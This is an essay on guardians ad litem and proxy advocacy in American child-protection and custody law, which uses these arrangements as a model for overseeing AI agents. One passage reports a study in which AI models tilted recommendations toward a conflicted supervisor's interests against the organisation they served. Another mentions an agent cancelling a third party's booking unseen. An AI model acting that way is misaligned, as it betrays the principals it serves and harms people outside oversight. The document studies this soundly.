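# Representing those who cannot speak for themselves: guardians ad litem as a model for AI advocates

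## What it means to act for someone who cannot instruct you

When an American child welfare agency asks a court to take a six-month-old girl from her parents, the judge appoints someone to speak for her. States must arrange this if they want federal child-abuse funding. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Representation of Children in the Child Welfare System* (2024) counts 41 states whose statutes provide for a guardian ad litem, an adult who protects someone's interests in one legal proceeding and has no authority outside it. "Ad litem" is Latin for "for the suit". The reference entry *Guardian Ad Litem* covers infants, the unborn and adults who are not mentally competent. Other people do similar work. A husband decides whether his unconscious wife should have surgery. A lawyer bargains in a bankruptcy for people who will fall ill from a company's product years later. All of them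 are proxy advocates, people who speak or act for a represented party who can neither instruct nor supervise them.

An adult who needs a lawyer chooses one. *The Guardian Ad Litem in Child Custody Cases* (Lidman and Hollingsworth, 1998) describes the exchange that follows. The lawyer explains the law and the likely outcomes, the client says what she wants, and the lawyer must then pursue it or withdraw. The client may accept an offer that the lawyer thinks is unfair. She can also ask what the lawyer has been doing and hire someone else if she dislikes the answer.

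That last power can hurt the person who uses it. Colorado Lawyer's *Guardians ad Litem* (2022) recounts the *Sorensen* divorce, in which the wife's lawyers suspected that a psychological impairment had left her unable to make even small financial decisions. They asked the court to appoint a guardian ad litem and told the judge that she opposed it. She fired them. Her new lawyer withdrew the request, the judge denied it without a hearing, and the divorce went ahead. A third lawyer later argued that mental illness had kept her from understanding what she had agreed to. In 2007 the Colorado Court of Appeals ruled that a judge cannot deny such a request without a hearing, and it sent the case back to determine whether she had been competent.

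A baby represented by a guardian ad litem did not pick her guardian and cannot say which home she would prefer. She does not know whether the guardian visited the house or read the file, and she cannot complain if the guardian did neither.

### The office and its neighbours

Colorado Lawyer traces guardians ad litem to Roman law and finds them in English common law by 1275. English guardianship began with property. The early guardians Lidman and Hollingsworth describe, from around the fourteenth century, looked after a dead father's land for his heir and had no duty to bring up the child. Their role became tied to parens patriae, the doctrine that the king had the power to protect infants and people the law then called "idiots" and "lunatics". The king delegated this power through his courts. In time the judges treated it as their own, and they appointed a guardian for the length of any lawsuit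 that involved a child or an incompetent adult.

At common law, according to the entry *Next Friend*, a "next friend" acted for a plaintiff and a guardian ad litem for a defendant. The defendant's guardian also served the court, which could not proceed against an infant until he had a guardian to answer for him, according to an old chancery report in the Maryland State Archives that follows English practice. If the guardian refused to act or died, the court appointed another. The Irish Statute Book's *County Officers and Courts (Ireland) Act, 1877*, let the judge in a local civil court replace a guardian by written order. Children have sometimes had a part in the choice. A Nevada statute, Trellis' *nrs 12050 appointment of guardian ad litem*, lets a child of 14 apply for a guardian, while a relative or friend may apply for a younger child.

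A guardian ad litem is easy to confuse with a general guardian or a medical surrogate. A general guardian manages a person's care and property, both in and out of court, and may do so for years. A medical surrogate, usually a relative, makes treatment decisions for a patient who cannot make them, whether or not there is a lawsuit. The patient may have named the surrogate in advance, which an infant cannot do.

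The third is the client's own lawyer, the role hardest to distinguish from a guardian ad litem's. A lawyer argues for what the client wants and keeps the client's confidences. A guardian ad litem investigates, forms a view of what would be good for the person and reports it to the judge, even if the person objects. In Kansas, a guardian ad litem who disagrees with the child must tell the court, and either of them can then ask for a second lawyer to argue the child's side. *Statutory Provisions For Guardians ad Litem* (Crowe, 2018) surveys every state's law on guardianship hearings for adults and finds that nearly a third of the states that use guardians ad litem list no duties for them. In five states the statutes mix the two jobs, so one lawyer may have to defend what a client wants while also advising the judge on what the client needs.

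### Three standards that can disagree

An advocate without a client's instructions needs another basis for decisions. One is *expressed wishes*, which are what the represented party says it wants. Another is *best interests*, which are what the advocate or the court judges to be good for that party, whatever it says. A third is *substituted judgment*, which is the decision the party would have made if able to decide.

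The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* has an example that separates them. A woman who identifies deeply with her intellect declares, while still competent, that she does not want her life prolonged if she develops Alzheimer's disease. Years later she has the disease, no longer cares about her intellect, and enjoys gardening and music. Suppose she now catches pneumonia. She says she wants to get better but refuses to go to hospital, where treatment would work best.

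An advocate who follows the woman's expressed wishes asks for antibiotic tablets at home and accepts the worse odds. One who follows her best interests sends her to hospital, since a few miserable days there would probably give her many more in the garden. One who uses substituted judgment asks only for care that keeps her comfortable, because when she could still weigh such questions, she had decided against prolonging this life.

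According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the conventional legal view is that a surrogate should follow the patient's advance directive if there is one, otherwise use substituted judgment, and rely on best interests only when the patient's values are unknown or never existed. Doctors let competent patients refuse treatment that would do them good, and on this view patients should not lose that right when they lose competence. But the patient still has interests now, and these may conflict with her earlier wishes. Ronald Dworkin gave authority to the earlier self once the patient can no longer act from conviction or a sense of who she is. Agnieszka Jaworska argued that a patient who still values things, such as her ties to her family, keeps her authority even if she is too confused to act on those values. The two would treat many patients with moderate dementia differently because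 they disagree about what autonomy consists of, which no medical test can settle.

Most of this does not apply to the six-month-old. She has no expressed wishes about custody and no values from which anyone could reconstruct a decision, which is why, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, substituted judgment does not coherently apply to infants. But under the American Bar Association's 2011 Model Act, a template for state laws reprinted in *Children's Justice* (Duquette, Orlebeke and colleagues, 2021), a child's lawyer follows the child's wishes where the child can direct the case and makes a substituted judgment where the child cannot. The commentary extends this to very young children, whose lawyers should try to see the world through the child's eyes. However, it recommends relying on child-development research, the child's legal interests and a preference for quick resolution.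 These would be much the same for any baby in her position, so it is hard to see how the result differs from a careful best-interests judgment. The two methods do differ for an eight-year-old who loves dancing, but less than they seem to, because on most accounts of well-being getting to dance is part of what is good for her.

The best-interests standard gives an advocate the most discretion. In *T.M.S.*, a 2019 Colorado case, a parent with an intellectual disability was fighting to keep parental rights, and the parent's own guardian ad litem argued for ending them. The guardian reasoned that the parent would be better off without the child, since poor parenting might one day lead to a charge of criminal negligence. The appeals court held that the trial judge should not have allowed this argument, because losing parental rights is, as a matter of law, not in a parent's best interests. Without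 that rule, the guardian's argument would have been an ordinary use of the standard.

### How an advocate can fail

Courts came to hold guardians personally liable for losses and to forbid them from dealing for their own benefit, and the modern law of fiduciaries grew from this. A fiduciary is someone who by law must act loyally and carefully for another person. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, sets out the usual ingredients: one party has discretion over interests central to another's welfare, and the other is vulnerable to those choices and relies on them. These are not enough, since employers also have such discretion over their workers. For Lange, the deciding factor is an undertaking, express or implied, to act in the other person's interest. Some roles, such as trustee, carry the duties from the moment a person takes them on. A guardian ad litem fits that pattern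 better than one based on reliance, because a baby does not knowingly rely on anybody. Colorado's courts have generally treated guardians ad litem as fiduciaries. In 2019 a committee of family and probate lawyers proposed a rule that would have ended the duty, but the state's rules committee rejected it.

Advocates can fail through incompetence as well as disloyalty. Duquette and colleagues describe children's lawyers who range from dedicated to inactive, and some courts have tolerated a good deal of inactivity. Lidman and Hollingsworth cite a 1992 Maryland decision, *John O. v. Jane O.*, under which a child's lawyer did not have to attend the trial and could send in a recommendation by letter afterwards. Even a lawyer with nothing to gain and no bias towards either parent can get the case wrong if they haven't heard the evidence.

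A conflict of interest is a tie or incentive that could pull the advocate away from the represented party. It exists whether or not the advocate gives in to it, and on Lange's account a fiduciary can breach a duty without harming anyone. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) gives the standard remedies: disclose the conflict, remove it or decline to serve. A baby cannot understand a disclosure, so someone else has to receive it. In *Black v. Black*, a 2018 Colorado case, a conservator (someone a court appoints to manage another person's money) failed to notify the court of a conflict. The conservator was liable for civil theft and had to pay three times the damages.

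Bias is a systematic tilt in an advocate's judgments, and an advocate can be biased without gaining anything personally. AI systems are an unusually clear example because they have no money of their own. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) tested eight leading AI models in settings where the model reported to a human supervisor with a conflict of interest, such as a bonus that depended on a decision. The models' recommendations shifted towards the supervisor's interests, even at the expense of the organisation they were supposed to serve, although nobody had instructed them to do this.

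A judge can ask an advocate about ties and payments, and can see from a thin report that the advocate did no work. But bias rarely shows in a single case, because a recommendation in favour of one parent may well be right. Detecting it requires comparing many cases, or running an experiment that changes one fact and keeps the others the same.

### When the advocate is an AI system

AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software, temporarily put ordinary adults in something like the baby's position. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) points out that people use agents precisely so that they can stop watching. The agent edits the code or changes the booking, and the user sees a summary. The paper examines 63 public papers and documents about such systems. Records of what the agent did were clearly visible in 37, but only one clearly showed a way for the user or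 anyone else to challenge an action. Developers may have safeguards they do not publish, so the audit measures only what outsiders can see.

People can lose control of an advocate because they are incapacitated or because they cannot judge its work. For unconscious patients, researchers have proposed preference predictors, models that estimate which treatment a patient would choose. Lange argues that someone who has relied on an AI assistant for months cannot inspect its training or verify that it operates in their interest. Unlike a baby, that user can at least leave. Lange replies that leaving does not protect people from choices the developer makes for its own reasons. This seems right about harm already done, but the user can still limit future harm by leaving, which an incapacitated patient cannot do.

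An agent's actions also affect third parties, people who never engaged it. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) describes products that call companies to dispute a bill or negotiate a price for their principal, the person or company whose instructions the agent follows. Whoever answers the phone is a third party. Shi and DiFranzo give the harsher example of a booking agent that cancels another passenger's travel. The passenger may get no notice and have no way to put it right.

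Courts and hospitals have long made arrangements for people who cannot supervise their own advocates, but how much of that experience applies to AI is an open question. We can compare these arrangements by who chooses the advocate, what standard the advocate follows, who checks the work, and who can remove the advocate.

An adult client usually chooses, instructs and evaluates her own lawyer, but a baby's guardian ad litem answers mainly to the judge. The Child Welfare Information Gateway's *Representation of Children in Child Abuse and Neglect Proceedings* (2012) found that the court makes the appointment in every state. The guardian recommends what seems to be in the child's best interests, and the judge who reads the recommendation is usually the only person in a position to notice if it is poor. There are some outside checks. Kansas requires its guardians ad litem to be lawyers, so they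 face professional discipline if they break the rules of conduct. Under the Bar Association's Model Act, a child's lawyer can also be liable for malpractice, but only the child can sue for damages, and a baby cannot do that unless another adult acts for her.

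## Guardians ad litem in American child protection courts

Before 1974, California had no law giving a child in an abuse or neglect case her own lawyer or guardian. That year Congress passed the Child Abuse Prevention and Treatment Act, which offers states money for child protection on certain conditions. One condition was that a guardian ad litem represent the child in every abuse or neglect case that reached a court. According to the California Court of Appeal's *In re Charles T* (2002), California promptly passed a law to qualify for the money, but the legislature mistakenly left out the guardian and had to add one in 1976.

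### The federal rule

A state that wants a grant under the Act sends the federal Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) a plan for using it, along with the governor's certification that the state meets 31 requirements. One is that the state enforces a law, or runs a statewide programme, with "provisions and procedures" requiring a guardian for every child victim whose case goes to court. The Administration for Children and Families (ACF), the part of HHS that runs the grants, oversees compliance. If ACF confirms a deficiency, it can demand a corrective plan, and a state that still does not fix the problem risks losing its grant.

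That threat is weaker than it sounds because the grants are small. They totalled $90.1 million in fiscal year 2020, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *ACF Cannot Ensure That All Child Victims of Abuse and Neglect* (2021). Fifty states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and four other territories shared this money, and ACF told them to prioritise infants exposed to drugs or alcohol when spending $60 million of it. Minnesota received about $434,000 a year between 2013 and 2017, according to the Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor's *Guardian ad Litem Program* (2018). Its guardian programme cost $16.1 million in 2017 and received none of the grant. A state that cared only about money would save more by giving up the grant than by keeping it and paying for guardians.

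The 1974 wording required only that someone be appointed "to represent the child", so a guardian could meet the requirement without ever meeting the child. By 1996 Congress had noticed that more and more guardians were doing this and giving courts uninformed recommendations. According to *2.1D. CAPTA, Assurances and Requirements, Guardian Ad Litems*, a page of the Administration for Children and Families' policy manual, this is why Congress specified the guardian's duties. Since then a guardian has had to learn "first-hand" about the child's circumstances and needs, and to advise the court on the child's best interests. Congress added a training requirement in 2003, and in 2010 it specified that the training must cover child development. Guardians must complete the training before their first appointment.

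Neither the Act nor the manual sets a number of visits or lists what a guardian should weigh in deciding what is best for a child. A guardian who relies entirely on a social worker's file clearly breaks the 1996 rule, but it is much less clear whether a single ten-minute visit is enough to comply.

### Lawyers, volunteers and teams

States can give the job to a lawyer, a paid employee who is not a lawyer, or a Court Appointed Special Advocate (CASA), a trained lay volunteer who investigates and makes recommendations in court on the child's behalf. Some states use teams in which a volunteer gathers the facts and a lawyer presents them. Most guardians follow the best-interests standard. But of the ten states the HHS Office of Inspector General studied, one told guardians to argue for the child's expressed wishes instead, and another required that every child's wishes be represented and, in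 some circumstances, the child's best interests too.

Maine's statute, *Appointment of guardian ad litem in child protection cases under Title 22*, is more detailed than the federal Act. A judge appoints the guardian by written order, on a form that sets the length of the appointment and the specific duties, and the guardian has no authority beyond that order. Within those limits, the guardian can see all relevant records, and no agency or person may withhold access to the child. The guardian must investigate, attend every child protection hearing unless the court grants an excuse, and send copies of any report to all the parties. The guardian must act in the child's best interests, but must also tell the court about any wishes the child has expressed, even when recommending the opposite.

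Maine guardians who testify do so under oath, and the other side can cross-examine them. A parent's lawyer can ask how often the guardian visited, but has little reason to question a recommendation that suits the parent. The child depends on someone else disliking the recommendation enough to test it. Maine also screens guardians before they take cases. Under the Maine Legislature's *Roster of guardians ad litem*, the state's highest court makes the rules for a list of approved guardians, including how to apply, what background checks to run and how to remove someone.

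For many years a federal regulation also barred the lawyer who presents the evidence of abuse from serving as the child's guardian ad litem. That lawyer has already taken a side on what happened to the child, usually on behalf of the child welfare agency. California's 1976 statute came close to the arrangement this rule was meant to prevent, because it made the social worker who brought the case the child's guardian unless the judge picked another adult. The state barred the presenting lawyer in 1984 but continued to allow the social worker. According to the California Court of Appeal, the federal government apparently required someone independent as a condition of funding, and California changed its law effective July 2001.

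Charles T. was born that same month and tested positive for cocaine. The juvenile court gave him a lawyer but no separate guardian, and later ended his mother's parental rights. She argued that without a guardian every order in the case was void. The appeals court disagreed, reasoning that Congress wanted a child to have one person who was independent of the other parties and had either a lawyer's knowledge or a CASA volunteer's training. The court said the boy's lawyer could fill both roles, and paying for two people would use up scarce money meant for abused children.

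The federal bar no longer exists. The Administration for Children and Families' *Technical Regulation* (2015) removed all the Act's regulations, on the ground that Congress had changed the Act too much since the agency wrote them. The Act's own clause on guardians does not mention the lawyer who presents the case. The bar therefore survives only where a state has its own version or a court reads a requirement of independence into the Act, as California's did.

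### What the inspector general found

In March 2018 the HHS Office of Inspector General surveyed and interviewed officials in the ten states with the most child victims in 2016, which together had 60 percent of the country's victims. It did not verify the answers or determine whether any state was breaking the law, so the findings are mostly what officials were willing to report about their own systems.

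ACF did not check whether children got guardians. It read the Act as requiring states to certify that they had "provisions and procedures", and it counted any state that did so as compliant. On this reading, ACF had no authority to verify the certification. It had required only one state to correct a problem with guardians, in 2011, because the state lacked a law on training. Since then it had not reviewed any state on the guardian requirement.

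ACF did have figures that might have prompted a review. States can report how many child victims received a guardian, and 36 did so for 2016. The rate was below 50 percent in 32 of those states, below 25 percent in 28, and below 10 percent in 13. ACF called these data unreliable, and its annual report described them as a likely undercount, "given the statutory requirement" that every such child have a guardian. This reasoning is circular, because the figures were supposed to show whether states were meeting that requirement.

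ACF was right about the undercount in at least some states, however. When the investigators asked the ten states to check their numbers, three supplied corrections and two others supplied figures they had never reported:

| State | Child victims, 2016 | Children with a guardian, as reported to ACF | Children with a guardian, as reported to the inspector general |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 68,663 | 23,288 | 26,504 |
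| Florida | 41,894 | 43 | 30,376 |
| Indiana | 28,430 | 7,946 | 24,569 |
| New York | 65,123 | none reported | 19,927 |
| Texas | 57,374 | none reported | 19,090 |

Florida's rate goes from about 0.1 percent to 73 percent. The newer figures still show no guardian for most victims in New York, Texas and California, but some victims' cases never go to court, and those children are not entitled to one. ACF had not worked out how many such cases there were, so nobody could tell from the national figures how much of the gap was due to bad record-keeping and how much to missing guardians.

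The interviews are better evidence that some children had no guardian. Officials in three of the ten states admitted that they could not always assign every child a guardian, although all three states had certified that they enforced the requirement. In one of the three, an advocate might review the paperwork of children on the waiting list without meeting them, which the state did not count as representation. Officials blamed a lack of money, too few guardians and, in some cases, judges who did not appoint them.

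Even children who have a guardian may get little of that person's time. In one state, each guardian represented 200 children on average. A guardian working 2,000 hours a year would have ten hours for each child, including travel, hearings and writing reports.

### Why a lack of complaints proves so little

Seven of the ten states told the investigators that every child in a court case had a guardian. Six of the seven said they assumed this because they had received no complaints. The seventh did not say whether it had received any.

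This inference works only if a missing guardian would probably have led to a complaint. Someone has to know that the child is entitled to a guardian, notice that there isn't one, find out where to complain and care enough to do it. A baby can do none of this. A nine-year-old in foster care could complain in principle, but she has probably never heard of a guardian ad litem, and she lacks the guardian who would be the adult best placed to complain for her.

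The other people in the courtroom have mixed reasons to speak up. Parents may be glad to avoid another investigator. The child welfare agency has one fewer person to contradict its recommendation. A judge who spoke up would be reporting a failure in their own court.

When a child without a guardian is unlikely to prompt a complaint, a lack of complaints is weak evidence that every child has one. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50 percent chance that every child has a guardian and a 50 percent chance that 1,000 children lack one. Suppose also that each child without a guardian has a 1 in 10,000 chance of prompting a complaint. Even if 1,000 children lack guardians, there is a 90 percent chance that the official receives no complaints. By Bayes' rule, receiving none should raise the official's confidence that every child has a guardian only from 50 percent to about 52 percent. If the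 chance of a complaint were 1 in 100, as it might be for adults whose lawyers failed to turn up, a lack of complaints would be close to proof that nobody was unrepresented. These numbers are invented, but a state that relies on complaints to find children without guardians is assuming something like the second case.

The HHS Office of Inspector General cites a December 2019 investigation by the Boston Globe and ProPublica, which found that most states, including several of the six, did not fully comply with the guardian requirement.

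Minnesota offers a better test because its auditors examined both the complaints and the guardians' work. The state's guardian programme recorded 25 formal complaints in fiscal year 2017, or about one for every 320 cases with a guardian. (The audit prints this as 0.003 percent, but it is about 0.3 percent.) At the end of that year, 523 cases that legally required a guardian did not have one. In programme data for 2016 and 2017, 12 percent of children had no recorded contact with their guardian in the first six months. Staff did not always enter their contacts, so the true share may be lower, but it would have been hard to tell from the complaints that the problem was anywhere near this size.

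Over three years, 70 percent of the complaints concerned family court, where parents fight each other over custody, although about four-fifths of the cases with guardians in 2017 were in juvenile court, which handles abuse and neglect. All four complaints that went to appeal came from parents. Parents' complaints can be valid. Some parents said a guardian had spent too little time with the children, and in one case a manager agreed that the guardian was not advocating for the child's best interests and assigned a new one. But a system that relies on parents to complain will mostly pick up the problems that bother them.

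Even people who could easily complain about a guardian often didn't. In a survey by the Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor, more than two-thirds of judges who had recently appointed guardians had been dissatisfied with a guardian's work at some point since January 2016. Only one of the dissatisfied judges had used the formal complaint process, though about 35 percent had contacted a supervisor. More than 40 members of the public brought concerns to the auditors, who could confirm formal complaints from only 12 of them. The complaint form was available only in English, and people had to find it online.

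Requests for guardians had the same weakness as a measure. Several judges had stopped asking for guardians, and one called asking "an exercise in futility". The low number in family court, 29 of the 523 cases without a guardian, is therefore not reassuring.

A state could find most of the children who have no guardian, without waiting for a complaint, by comparing its list of open abuse and neglect cases with its list of appointments. This can be difficult because courts, guardian programmes and child welfare agencies often keep separate databases, and in some states the records never leave the county. But Florida and Indiana produced documented figures when asked. To find out whether guardians do the work, a supervisor also has to read a sample of files and go along on some visits.

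### Caseloads and supervision in Minnesota

Minnesota's auditors did read files. Concerns from legislators and the public about training and oversight had helped prompt the audit, which legislators ordered in 2017.

Minnesota's programme was short of staff. Between fiscal years 2015 and 2017, abuse and neglect cases rose by 25 percent, while staff grew by only 13 percent. Managers wanted full-time guardians to carry no more than 30 cases each, but the median was 40, and a few had the equivalent of more than 100. Only one of the ten judicial districts met the target. In the district that covers Minneapolis, children in juvenile court waited a median of 41 days for a guardian, compared with one day in two other districts. The National Association of Counsel for Children recommends that lawyers acting as guardians take no more than 100 children at once. The average in the most stretched state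 in the federal study was twice that. Minnesota's figures are not directly comparable because they count cases, which can include several children.

Guardians and children had a median of four contacts in the first six months, totaling two and a half hours. Some may have been phone calls or emails. The auditors also examined 124 randomly chosen cases in five districts. State law tells guardians to observe children at home and to interview parents and caregivers. In 56 percent of the cases, the auditors could not find evidence that the guardian had done all of this. The sample was too small to represent the whole state, and guardians may have made visits without recording them, which a supervisor could not have known from the file either.

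Two reports from the same county show how much depended on which guardian a child got. One guardian, two months into a case, reported the girl's grades and attendance, named the school social worker as the source and gave the dates of their conversations. The other, more than four months into a similar case, named the girl's school and wrote "Unknown to this guardian ad litem" about her medical care.

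Supervisors were poorly placed to correct this. The programme's board had set few standards and no limit on caseloads. Managers reviewed reports and watched guardians in court, but some rarely opened the case files behind the reports. In about 60 percent of the sampled cases, the file had no record of at least one interview that the guardian had cited. The board had formally evaluated the programme's administrator only once in six and a half years. Minnesota's Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that guardians are immune from civil liability for work within their role, so lawsuits don't make up for the weak supervision. A party to the case can ask the judge to remove a guardian for cause, but this again requires somebody to notice a problem and object.

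Judges were much more satisfied than the files would suggest. About 90 percent of those who had recently appointed guardians agreed that the reports contained enough evidence and were useful. The auditors did not assess whether the recommendations were right, so the judges may have had good reason to be satisfied. But a judge cannot tell from the finished report whether the guardian summarised an interview fairly or left out something important. The judge's approval is therefore a weak check on the investigation, even if it is a reasonable one on the writing.

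Volunteers, who typically had two cases each, had more time than employees. Ninety-five percent of the volunteers who answered the auditors' survey said they could complete their duties on each case, while 63 percent of full-time employees said they could not. But volunteers made up 62 percent of the guardians and handled only 13 percent of the cases, so relying on them would have meant recruiting many more. Sydow and Taylor (2017), in *Assessment of the Organizational Structure and Service Delivery Model of the Minnesota*, recommended moving towards an all-employee workforce because they expected more consistent work and a more sustainable programme. They also found that supervision varied widely between districts. Neither study measured whether children fared better with volunteers or with employees, which would be the most useful thing to know before replacing one with the other.

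### What has changed by 2026

In 2021 the HHS Office of Inspector General recommended that ACF look for states that leave children without guardians, offer help to states that struggle to appoint them, and help states fix their data. ACF replied that it had no legal authority or funding from Congress for such monitoring, and the department's lawyers agreed with its reading of the Act. The inspector general answered that ACF could ask Congress for the authority.

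In July 2026 the HHS Office of Inspector General still listed all three recommendations as "Open Unimplemented". An update on the first, once expected in July 2024, is now expected in July 2026.

In policies from 2019 and 2020, the Administration for Children and Families told states that they could use federal foster care money, under Title IV-E of the Social Security Act, to help pay for independent lawyers for children and parents. The change came after the inspector general's interviews, so it may have eased some of the shortages that officials described. States that rely on CASA volunteers may not be able to spend the money on those volunteers.

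Congress last reauthorised the Child Abuse Prevention and Treatment Act in December 2010 and amended parts of it in January 2019. CWLA, an association of child welfare organisations, was still asking for a reauthorisation and more money in its *2026 Legislative Agenda* (2026). Two bills from 2026 would amend the Act for other purposes. One would strengthen resources for tribal nations (Office of Rep. Adelita Grijalva, *Grijalva, Warren, Murkowski, Reintroduce Bipartisan, Bicameral Bill to Enhance Child Abuse Prevention*, 2026). The other is for children whose relatives are raising them outside foster care (U.S. Senate, *Help Grandfamilies Prevent Child Abuse Act*, 2026).

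A bill introduced in the House in May 2026 would do more for representation than the Act does, and would work through the foster care law. PolicySoup's *H.R. 8997 (119th)* (2026), a page on a legislation-tracking site, describes it as requiring states to guarantee legal representation to both children and parents in child protection proceedings. Using the foster care law would put much more federal money behind the requirement than the Act's small grants. By mid-2026 the bill had not moved past the House Committee on Ways and Means.

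## Morgan v. Getter: when the child's lawyer also advises the court

Guaranteeing every child a lawyer would leave open whether that lawyer should argue the child's case or advise the judge. Many American guardians ad litem have done both. In *Morgan v. Getter*, Justice Abramson (2014) wrote for a unanimous Kentucky Supreme Court that one person should not do both in a custody dispute between parents. The federal rule on guardians applies only to abuse and neglect cases, so it did not govern this case.

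### A report the mother could not question

Fonda Morgan and Daniel Getter divorced in 2003. She had sole custody of their two daughters, and he had reasonable visitation. In July 2011 Getter, by then a truck driver in Florida, asked the family court for custody of the younger daughter, A.G., who was almost sixteen. He alleged that Morgan had a history of abuse. The older daughter had just turned 18 and was moving to a college within an hour of his home.

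The judge appointed a guardian ad litem to "help the Court decide the case properly". The guardian, a lawyer, interviewed A.G. and both parents and visited Morgan's home. He apparently relied on what Getter and A.G. told him about the Florida home. A.G. wanted to live near her sister and described a volatile relationship with her mother. The guardian recommended the move, reasoning that a motivated student who had done well in Kentucky would do as well in Florida. He discounted Morgan's more serious accusations against Getter because she had let A.G. visit Getter.

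At the hearing, Morgan asked to call the guardian as a witness. The judge refused because the guardian was "like" A.G.'s representative, and told Morgan she could question the people the guardian had interviewed. The guardian then examined witnesses and made objections as A.G.'s lawyer, while his report went into evidence. The judge ordered joint custody, with A.G. living mainly with Getter, and cited the guardian's recommendation.

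A.G. turned 18 before the Supreme Court heard the appeal, so the ruling could no longer affect where she lived. The court ruled anyway because the question would keep coming up and trial judges needed guidance. It applied the federal test for fair procedure, which weighs the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake without the extra safeguard, and the government's interest in not providing it. Morgan had lost nearly all daily contact with her daughter, the report was almost entirely against her, and the state had no real interest in preventing its author from testifying. The court held that parents in custody disputes have a right to cross-examine the author of any report that the judge may rely on as evidence.

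Questioning the people mentioned in the report would have tested the guardian's facts but not his reasoning. The divorce decree entitled Getter to visitation, so Morgan may have let A.G. go because she thought she had to. Only the guardian could have said whether he had considered this.

It was also unclear which standard the guardian had followed. The trial judge seems to have expected an independent view of A.G.'s best interests, but the report never used that phrase, and Abramson thought the guardian had understood his job as supporting what A.G. wanted. A judge who mistook such a report for independent advice would count the girl's preference twice, once as her own wish and again as a neutral adult's conclusion.

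### Why the two jobs collide

An investigator has to disclose information that a lawyer has to keep secret, and can be questioned as a witness, while a lawyer argues from other people's evidence. Kentucky's professional rules, like those of other states, bar lawyers from acting as advocates at a hearing where they are likely to be a necessary witness. The trial judge apparently shielded the guardian from questioning because of that rule. The Supreme Court held that the parent's constitutional right takes priority over it, so one person cannot do both jobs properly.

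Confidentiality poses a harder problem for the child. *Guardian Ad Litem Representation of Children in Florida Dependency Courts* (Moore, 2021) describes two cases with opposite outcomes. In Colorado's *Gabriesheski*, prosecutors charged a man with sexually assaulting his 16-year-old stepdaughter, who later recanted. They wanted her guardian ad litem, a lawyer, to testify that her mother had pressured her. In 2011 the state's supreme court held that attorney-client privilege did not protect what the girl had told the guardian. In Florida's *R.L.R.*, a missing child had his own lawyers as well as a guardian. The lawyers knew where he was but refused to tell the judge because he had instructed them not to. An appeals court upheld their refusal in 2013, despite its concern for his safety.

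Moore, a lawyer in Florida's guardian ad litem office, argues that courts should not encourage children to keep secrets from the judge who is protecting them. This worry is reasonable when a child is missing. But a child who learns that the guardian repeats everything may stop talking. Brooks, in *When a Child Needs a Lawyer*, draws on about five years of representing children in New Jersey abuse and neglect cases. She advises guardians to stop asking about abuse when a child resists, because the trust this earns can lead to more reliable answers later. Guardians who cannot promise confidentiality will have a harder time earning that trust, so the judge may learn less even if they report everything they know.

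Under *Morgan*, a Kentucky judge who mainly wants information can appoint an investigator, often called a friend of the court. The investigator works for the judge, may recommend an outcome, lets the parents see the file and answers their questions at the hearing. A judge who wants the child to have an advocate can appoint a guardian ad litem. The guardian also investigates, but then calls witnesses and argues from the evidence like any other lawyer. The guardian should not file a report, testify or make recommendations. The judge may appoint either, both or neither.

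Much of the old arrangement's appeal was its cost. One person could serve as both the judge's adviser and the children's lawyer, for a fee that many presumed was capped at $500 and that the state might pay. Separating the jobs can mean paying two people. Shiffman (2025), in *Understanding the Ethical and Procedural Variances of FOCs or GALs*, advises Kentucky lawyers to think about which role a case needs before asking for an appointment.

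### The argument over wishes and best interests

Abramson decided that the guardian, as the child's lawyer, should argue for the child's best interests. Many scholars object to this approach and want lawyers to take instructions from children as they would from adults.

The scholars' most technical objection is that professional rules require a lawyer to pursue the client's goals. Abramson replied that the rules also allow protective action for a client with diminished capacity. The rule she cited applies when such a client is at risk of substantial harm and cannot adequately look after their own interests, but she extended it to any child whose wish is significantly at odds with the child's long-term interests. A child who wants to return to a violent home meets both tests, while one who wants to live with the parent in the worse school district may meet only hers. Her reply is therefore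 much stronger for dangerous choices than for ordinary disagreements.

Critics also doubt that lawyers know what is good for children, especially children whose backgrounds are very different from their own. Abramson accepted that overworked lawyers had sometimes followed their own preconceptions about family life. She thought training, the duty of competence and the statute's list of best-interests factors would keep most lawyers reasonably objective. Those safeguards should help, but she cited no measurements of how much bias remains.

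Another objection is that best-interests lawyers silence children. Kentucky law requires the judge to consider a child's wishes about custody. Under *Morgan*, a guardian who disagrees with the child should also tell the judge what the child wants and why the guardian concluded otherwise, unless the child objects to the disclosure. The judge then hears the wish, but only briefly and from the lawyer arguing against it. One parent in a custody case is usually asking for the same thing as the child, so this limitation matters more when the child wants something neither parent does, such as staying with a sibling.

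*NACC Recommendations for Representation of Children in Abuse and Neglect Cases* (Katner, McCarthy and colleagues, 2001), written for the National Association of Counsel for Children, sets out the arguments for and against lawyers following a child's wishes. Supporters say this approach gives the child a voice, keeps lawyers in a role they understand, and prevents "relaxed advocacy", in which lawyers who need not follow a client's instructions also neglect their other duties. Critics answer that young children cannot direct a case and older ones may direct it badly.

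Supporters reply that a lawyer can first try to talk the child out of a harmful choice. Under the American Bar Association's 1996 standards, a lawyer who thinks the child's wish would seriously harm the child may ask for a separate guardian ad litem and keep arguing for what the child wants. Abramson considered it impractical to give children two representatives, but she also expected the lawyer and child to disagree in only a few cases. If she was right, appointing a second person only in those cases should not cost much.

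### An infant, a frightened six-year-old and a capable sixteen-year-old

An infant has no wishes about custody for a lawyer to follow. The American Academy of Matrimonial Lawyers concludes that a child who cannot direct a lawyer should not have one. This rule prevents a lawyer from presenting personal opinions as a client's instructions, but it also leaves the infant without anyone whose job is to press for a quick decision or appeal a bad one. The infant's best interests are the better standard for the lawyer to follow, mostly because there is no real alternative. This standard works best when the judge also has an investigator whom the parents can question, since the infant cannot correct anyone's mistakes.

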